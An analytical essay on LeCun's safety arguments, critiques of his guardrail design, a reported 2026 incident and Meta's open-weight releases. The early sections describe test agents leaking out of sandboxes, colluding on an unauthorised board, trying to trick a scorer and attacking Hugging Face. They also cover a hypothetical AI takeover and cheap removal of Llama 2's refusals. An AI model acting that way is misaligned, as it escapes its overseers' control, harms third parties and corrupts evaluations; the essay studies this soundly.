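Suppose a robot has to bring someone coffee. The short route passes close to a toddler and has a task cost of 2 and a total guardrail cost of 10. The long route lets the coffee cool, so its task cost is 5, but its guardrail cost is 0. The totals are 12 and 5, so the robot takes the long route. LeCun thinks this approach is much safer than the current practice of relying on fine-tuning to make language models safe. He wants systems that are safe "by design", as he put it in a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

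In the same slides he argued that language models "are not controllable". If each word fragment has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n fragments is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1 in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 fragments has a 37% chance of being right. The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. A model that notices and corrects a mistake breaks the second assumption, so the result is too pessimistic. The argument is also awkward for LeCun because it implies that the machines now in use are uncontrollable, while his reassurance about extinction concerns a kind of machine he has yet to build.

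Byrnes argues that the machine LeCun proposed in his 2022 paper would not be safe as described. LeCun suggests giving it drives resembling hunger, pain and curiosity. A machine driven to avoid an empty battery, and able to predict that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply without asking. Byrnes says removing these drives would not be enough, because the machine may need curiosity to learn and because useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentive.

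The paper also suggests drives that should make the machine kind, such as pleasure at seeing people happy. It describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is joyful or is praising the robot. Engineers train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it and place it in the cost module. A machine that strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin, so that they thanked it deliriously, might then score very well.

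Byrnes doesn't predict that particular outcome, but he argues that the frozen network, having learned from ordinary scenes, will make mistakes on strange ones, and that the planner is searching for low costs. In the coffee example, suppose the toddler is under a blanket and the guardrail fails to recognise a child. The short route now costs 2 + 0, and the robot takes it. A planner that compares millions of possible actions will tend to find such errors, because it can't tell an action with a wrongly low cost from a good one. The trainable critic has the same weakness. Freezing the guardrails stops training from eroding them, but it also preserves any mistakes in them until engineers replace the guardrails.

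One reader replied to Byrnes that the cost module would receive the world model's representation of a scene, not the raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease part of the problem, but asked how a fixed module could keep reading a representation that changes as the world model learns. Another reader proposed changes to the design in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people are sometimes kind even though human brains have selfish drives, but he shows that LeCun had not supplied one. LeCun's statement that "we set their goals" therefore describes what he hopes to achieve.

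LeCun's slides say he expects to get there "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". A sandbox is a closed computing environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. Three years later, OpenAI's sandboxes failed during a test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on their own) on computer security problems. Some were impossible to solve because of an oversight. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

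LeCun told Forlini in October that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he called totally preventable. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity, a criticism an OpenAI safety researcher had also made that week.

By then three outside investigators had examined the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the evidence on motive comes from the reasoning the agents wrote down before acting. The agents' main aim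 seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. They already had a way of producing the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope of their work. The other half of his explanation fits the findings poorly, because OpenAI had asked the agents to solve specified problems, and agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was out of scope. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

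LeCun is correct in a looser sense, since the agents were pursuing a passing score on tests that OpenAI had given them. But this looser claim supports Hinton and Byrnes's point, because the agents pursued a goal people had set in a way those people had not intended, without needing any wish to dominate. LeCun's guardrails are meant to prevent this, but they too would be a score that a capable planner tries to improve.

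Cotra also disputes that better security would be enough. She told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that focusing only on securing the test environment is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives are the same, will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. A developer that corrected those motives would depend less on a perfect sandbox. LeCun could reply that this is why he wants to replace language models, but that does little to reduce the risk while companies continue to deploy them.

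The incident is limited evidence about extinction. It shows that agents can cooperate in large numbers to get round restrictions without anyone telling them to, which makes Vold's second and third premises less hypothetical than they were in 2017. It does not show agents trying to harm people or to keep power. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of activity and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so they may have missed evidence that would make the incident more or less worrying.

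Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion than LeCun. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That operation might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control its research, while governments came to depend on the same systems. Her view deserves weight because she had read the agents' messages, but "halfway" describes how serious the behaviour was, not the probability of a takeover. The incident provides evidence for the early steps of her sequence but very little for the later ones.

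After Heaven quoted him in 2023, Bengio became one of the field's most alarmed researchers, chiefly because of AI systems' potential for self-preservation and deception. In January 2026, before the break-in, he told Goldman (2026) that his new research had improved his outlook on safety "by a big margin". In October, Forlini still counted him and Hinton as deeply concerned, which left LeCun as the only one of the three Turing Award winners who was not.

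## Meta's open models and the reorganisation of its research

LeCun's view of the risks suited Meta's policy of giving language models away, which began with OPT-175B in May 2022. The model had 175 billion parameters, as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta gave the full version only to researchers who applied for it, under a non-commercial licence, but anyone could download the smaller versions. Meta also published the engineers' logbook, a kind of record outsiders rarely saw, with more than 100 pages on the bugs, crashes and restarts during three months of training.

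Pineau told Heaven that there had been many conversations about how to release the model in a way that let the team sleep at night. She rejected the view that a model could be too dangerous to publish, and thought it was not a researcher's attitude. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, welcomed the release but asked whether Meta had tested the model rigorously enough and whether the likely benefits outweighed harms such as misinformation.

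Galactica made her question more pressing six months later. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks, encyclopedia entries and similar texts, and presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing articles. Users found that it would write an encyclopedia entry on the history of bears in space. It also invented papers, sometimes crediting them to real scientists, and false citations are hard to spot in a specialist field. Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems tested it on subjects he knew and found its answers wrong or biased but authoritative in tone.

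Meta withdrew only the public demonstration. Researchers could still download the model, and Meta could not delete the copies they already had.

### Llama's leak and Llama 2's licence

Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and again offered it to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, which made the approval process largely pointless. In June US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before distributing the model.

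Meta's next release, Llama 2, was more open because companies could use it commercially. It came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with a base version and a version trained for conversation.

Meta's technical paper described the safety work on the conversational version. People compared pairs of answers more than a million times, and Meta used their choices to train two scoring networks, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It kept the two apart because the aims conflict: a refusal is safe but often useless. During reinforcement learning, an answer's score was

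R = R_safety, if the request was marked as risky or R_safety < 0.15; otherwise R = R_helpfulness.

An answer to an ordinary request that scores 0.9 for helpfulness keeps that score if its safety score is 0.6, but receives only 0.1 if its safety score is 0.1. More than 350 people also tried to provoke harmful answers, and Meta used their findings in further training. But the basic version had none of this safety training, and anyone could download it just as easily.

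Llama 2's licence excluded some of Meta's largest competitors. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) reported that any company with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Snapchat had reached 750 million earlier that year, and WeChat had passed 700 million in 2016. The clause counted users only in that month, so it did not affect small companies that later grew past the threshold. Another clause prohibited everyone from using Llama 2 to improve other large language models.

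### Scrutiny, misuse and strategy

Pineau argued that openness lets outsiders find faults a developer misses. They can download a model, study its internal calculations, fine-tune it and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. A company that offers a model only as an online service can change or withdraw it at any time.

LeCun puts more weight on who controls the technology. In his January 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, he said that AI would become a platform that other products run on, and that most platforms end up open source. He expects AI assistants to supply much of what people read and hear, so he wants many of them, with different languages, values and political leanings, for the same reason a country needs a varied press. Small companies that cannot afford to train their own model also take a strategic risk if they depend on one a supplier controls.

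This is a good argument for open models, but such models give users little protection against the company that makes them. Someone who has downloaded Llama 2 can keep it indefinitely but cannot make Meta release its successor. As long as most users cannot afford to train a leading model, they depend on a few companies' willingness to keep publishing theirs.

Critics of open weights point out that a release is permanent. Once others have copies of a model, the company can no longer watch for misuse, block a user or correct a fault for everyone at once, as it can with a model on its own computers. Anyone who has the parameters can also undo the safety training by training the model further. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed nearly all refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Licence terms are also hard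 to enforce. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta said its terms prohibited this, but it could not take the model back.

Supporters of open weights argue that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds to the tools people already have. If a search engine or another free model would help a criminal just as much, withholding this one achieves little. That argument was fairly convincing for Llama 2, which was weaker than GPT-4, a model anyone could pay to use. It becomes less convincing as models improve, because the first open model with a dangerous ability does add danger. Wrongly releasing a model is also worse than wrongly withholding one, because a release can't be undone. So the disagreement is mostly about how soon models will be dangerous enough for this to matter, and whether people defending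 against attacks will benefit from the same models in time.

A more sceptical explanation of Meta's openness is commercial. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told Robison that Meta wanted to become the default provider, and that a capable free model would make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price. Rajesh Kandaswamy of Gartner thought the 700-million clause was meant to stop large competitors from benefiting. Meta declined to comment. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, agreed that Llama 2 was not fully open source, but said it was far more open than other leading language models of the previous few years.

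Zuckerberg later made a point similar to the analysts' in a July 2024 letter defending open models, where he wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business. The public benefits are real even if the motive is commercial, but they might end if Meta starts selling access, because it would then have less reason to give its models away.

### FAIR's loss of position, 2022 to 2025

FAIR's place in the company changed several times during these releases. In June 2022 Meta moved the laboratory into Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets. In February 2023, the month Meta released the first Llama, Zuckerberg set up a separate product group for generative AI. FAIR researchers had built that model, but the new group took over later versions. Two of those researchers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left and co-founded the French AI company Mistral.

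Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Meta had advertised a ranking for it on a popular comparison site that came from an experimental version, not the one people could download. In January 2026 LeCun told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in the people involved. Pineau announced in April 2025 that she was leaving, and Rob Fergus, who had helped found FAIR, took over the laboratory.

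In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. MIT Technology Review mentions the deal only in passing and calls it an acquisition, although Meta bought a minority stake. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included FAIR. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, now reported to Wang.

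Meta split the new organisation into four groups in August. Wang ran TBD Lab, which trained the largest models, while FAIR remained a separate group. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the organisation, including some at FAIR, but none at TBD Lab. Other outlets broke the news of these changes, and the magazine's interview with LeCun does not describe them.

LeCun had already publicly disagreed with the company's direction. Tech Brew (2025) quotes him telling an MIT symposium that he had "been not making friends" in Silicon Valley, including at Meta, by predicting that world models would replace today's language models within three to five years. He told Zuckerberg in November that he was leaving, according to The Next Web. By 19 December he was in talks to raise money for AMI Labs at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune.

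In June 2026 Meta hired Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, she is vice-president of AI research and will help shape Meta's work on AI safety and security. "Research chief" overstates the job, since she did not take over LeCun's post or all of Meta's research. She reports to Nat Friedman, one of the leaders of Superintelligence Labs, according to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*. Her co-founders at Virtue AI, which tests AI agents and builds safeguards for them, also joined Meta.

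### LeCun's explanation and Meta's

When MIT Technology Review asked LeCun whether Meta had wasted its lead in AI, he praised FAIR's research but criticised Meta's record of turning it into products. He said that he had not agreed with all of Zuckerberg's decisions, but that Zuckerberg had done what he thought best for the company. His one example of a decision he disagreed with was the closure of FAIR's robotics group, which he called a strategic mistake. He denied any resentment and said that Meta might become AMI Labs' first customer.

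The history of Llama supports part of this account. FAIR produced a model that developers worldwide wanted, and some of the people who built it then started a competitor. But LeCun was not a neutral judge of the robotics decision, since robots are among the most obvious uses for the world models he wanted to build. Meta had also not abandoned robots, as it had formed a team in Reality Labs in February 2025 to work on humanoid ones.

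Meta's explanation comes mainly from Wang's memos to staff, which reporters obtained. In August 2025 Wang described FAIR as a source of ideas that TBD Lab would test in its larger training runs. In October he justified the job cuts by saying that smaller teams need fewer conversations to reach a decision and give each person more responsibility. Wang was defending his own reorganisation, so his account is as partial as LeCun's.

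Despite the bitterness of the reorganisation, Wang and LeCun agree that too few of FAIR's ideas had been reaching Meta's main models. LeCun has complained about this, and Wang's plan to feed FAIR's ideas into those models makes sense only if it was true. They disagree about which research Meta should fund. LeCun's programme is meant to replace large language models, so it is of little use to a laboratory that exists to improve the next one.

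Meta's later results partly support Wang's side. Lambert (2026) judged in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta introduced in October 2026, were very strong on traditional benchmarks, behind Anthropic's best models but similar to OpenAI's and Google's. The reorganisation may have repaired Meta's language models. Whether Meta was wrong to give up LeCun's research depends on how well world models eventually work.

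### What Meta still gives away

Meta kept the parameters of both Muse Wonder models private, as it had in April 2026 with the first Muse Spark, its first big model since the reorganisation. In September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta still planned to release the parameters of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to release those of version 1.3, then its most capable model. The article also noted that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some requirements unless it classes them as carrying systemic risk. The law therefore gives Meta little extra reason to open its strongest models.

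Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion of them for each word fragment. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 816 gigabytes, and Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A small laboratory or company can therefore run it without sending its data to anyone else.

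Meta gave this version extra safety training because it would be open, and says that the model met the company's own thresholds for release. It also tells developers which software to use for further training, which they could also use to weaken the safeguards. Lambert ranks the model behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models that had come out in July and August. This strengthens Meta's case for release, because anyone looking for a more capable model to misuse already had one.

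The licence sets a stricter threshold for commercial use than Llama 2's did. According to Lambert, a company that uses the model in its products needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business earns more than $20 million a month. This affects many ordinary companies, whereas Llama 2's threshold affected only a handful of the world's largest internet companies. Products must also display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms extend to the model's outputs and to models derived from it, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on text it generates. Internal research and internal applications are allowed. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, but a company with cautious lawyers may prefer a model with a simpler licence.

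Meta said in 2024 that selling access to its models was not its business, but it now sells access, keeps its best models closed and releases an older one. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists a discounted version at $0.10 per million word fragments of input and $0.20 per million of output, on condition that Meta may train on both. Safety may have played a part in the change, since Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. But one would also expect this change if Meta had been open largely for commercial reasons.

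### China's lead and AMI Labs' silence

LeCun had expected Meta's retreat from open models. In January he told MIT Technology Review that American companies were becoming less transparent as competition grew, which he called a strategic mistake. About Meta he said only "we'll see". He said that all the main open platforms were Chinese and that universities and start-ups outside the United States had largely adopted them. He praised the Chinese models and their engineers, but worried that people would eventually have to choose between closed American assistants and Chinese ones that need retraining before they will discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

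His observation was still correct in October, though Lambert estimated that Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without them, more than twenty Chinese models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert also found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, so Muse Spark Open could be widely used without being the best.

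LeCun presents AMI Labs as a leading AI company that is neither American nor Chinese, and so as an answer to the same problem. Oreskovic (2026) reported in March that it had raised $1.03 billion from backers including Nvidia, Jeff Bezos's investment company and Singapore's Temasek, the largest first funding round any European start-up had completed. The investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before their investment and $4.53 billion after it, which gives them a stake of about 23%. The company had no product, so they were paying for LeCun's reputation and research programme.

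In January LeCun named possible uses for world models, such as predicting the behaviour of jet engines, steelworks and chemical plants from thousands of sensors. By September the company was saying much less. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said at the All In conference that it would discuss its plans when it was ready, according to Begeek's *World models* (2026). ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that he said the company was in a "research and building phase". Alex de Vigan, whose company Physicl supplies data to world-model developers, told reporters that he did not know what they used the data for and could make better data if he did.

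Begeek attributes the silence to fear that OpenAI, Anthropic or another competitor would enter any market that AMI Labs revealed. This is awkward for LeCun, who had criticised American companies for becoming secretive because of competition. But AMI Labs is keeping its products and customers secret, while LeCun has continued to publish research on JEPAs. He argues for openness in models that other people can adapt, which a company can release without announcing its business plans. When AMI Labs has a model valuable enough to sell, it will face the same choice as Meta about whether to release it openly.
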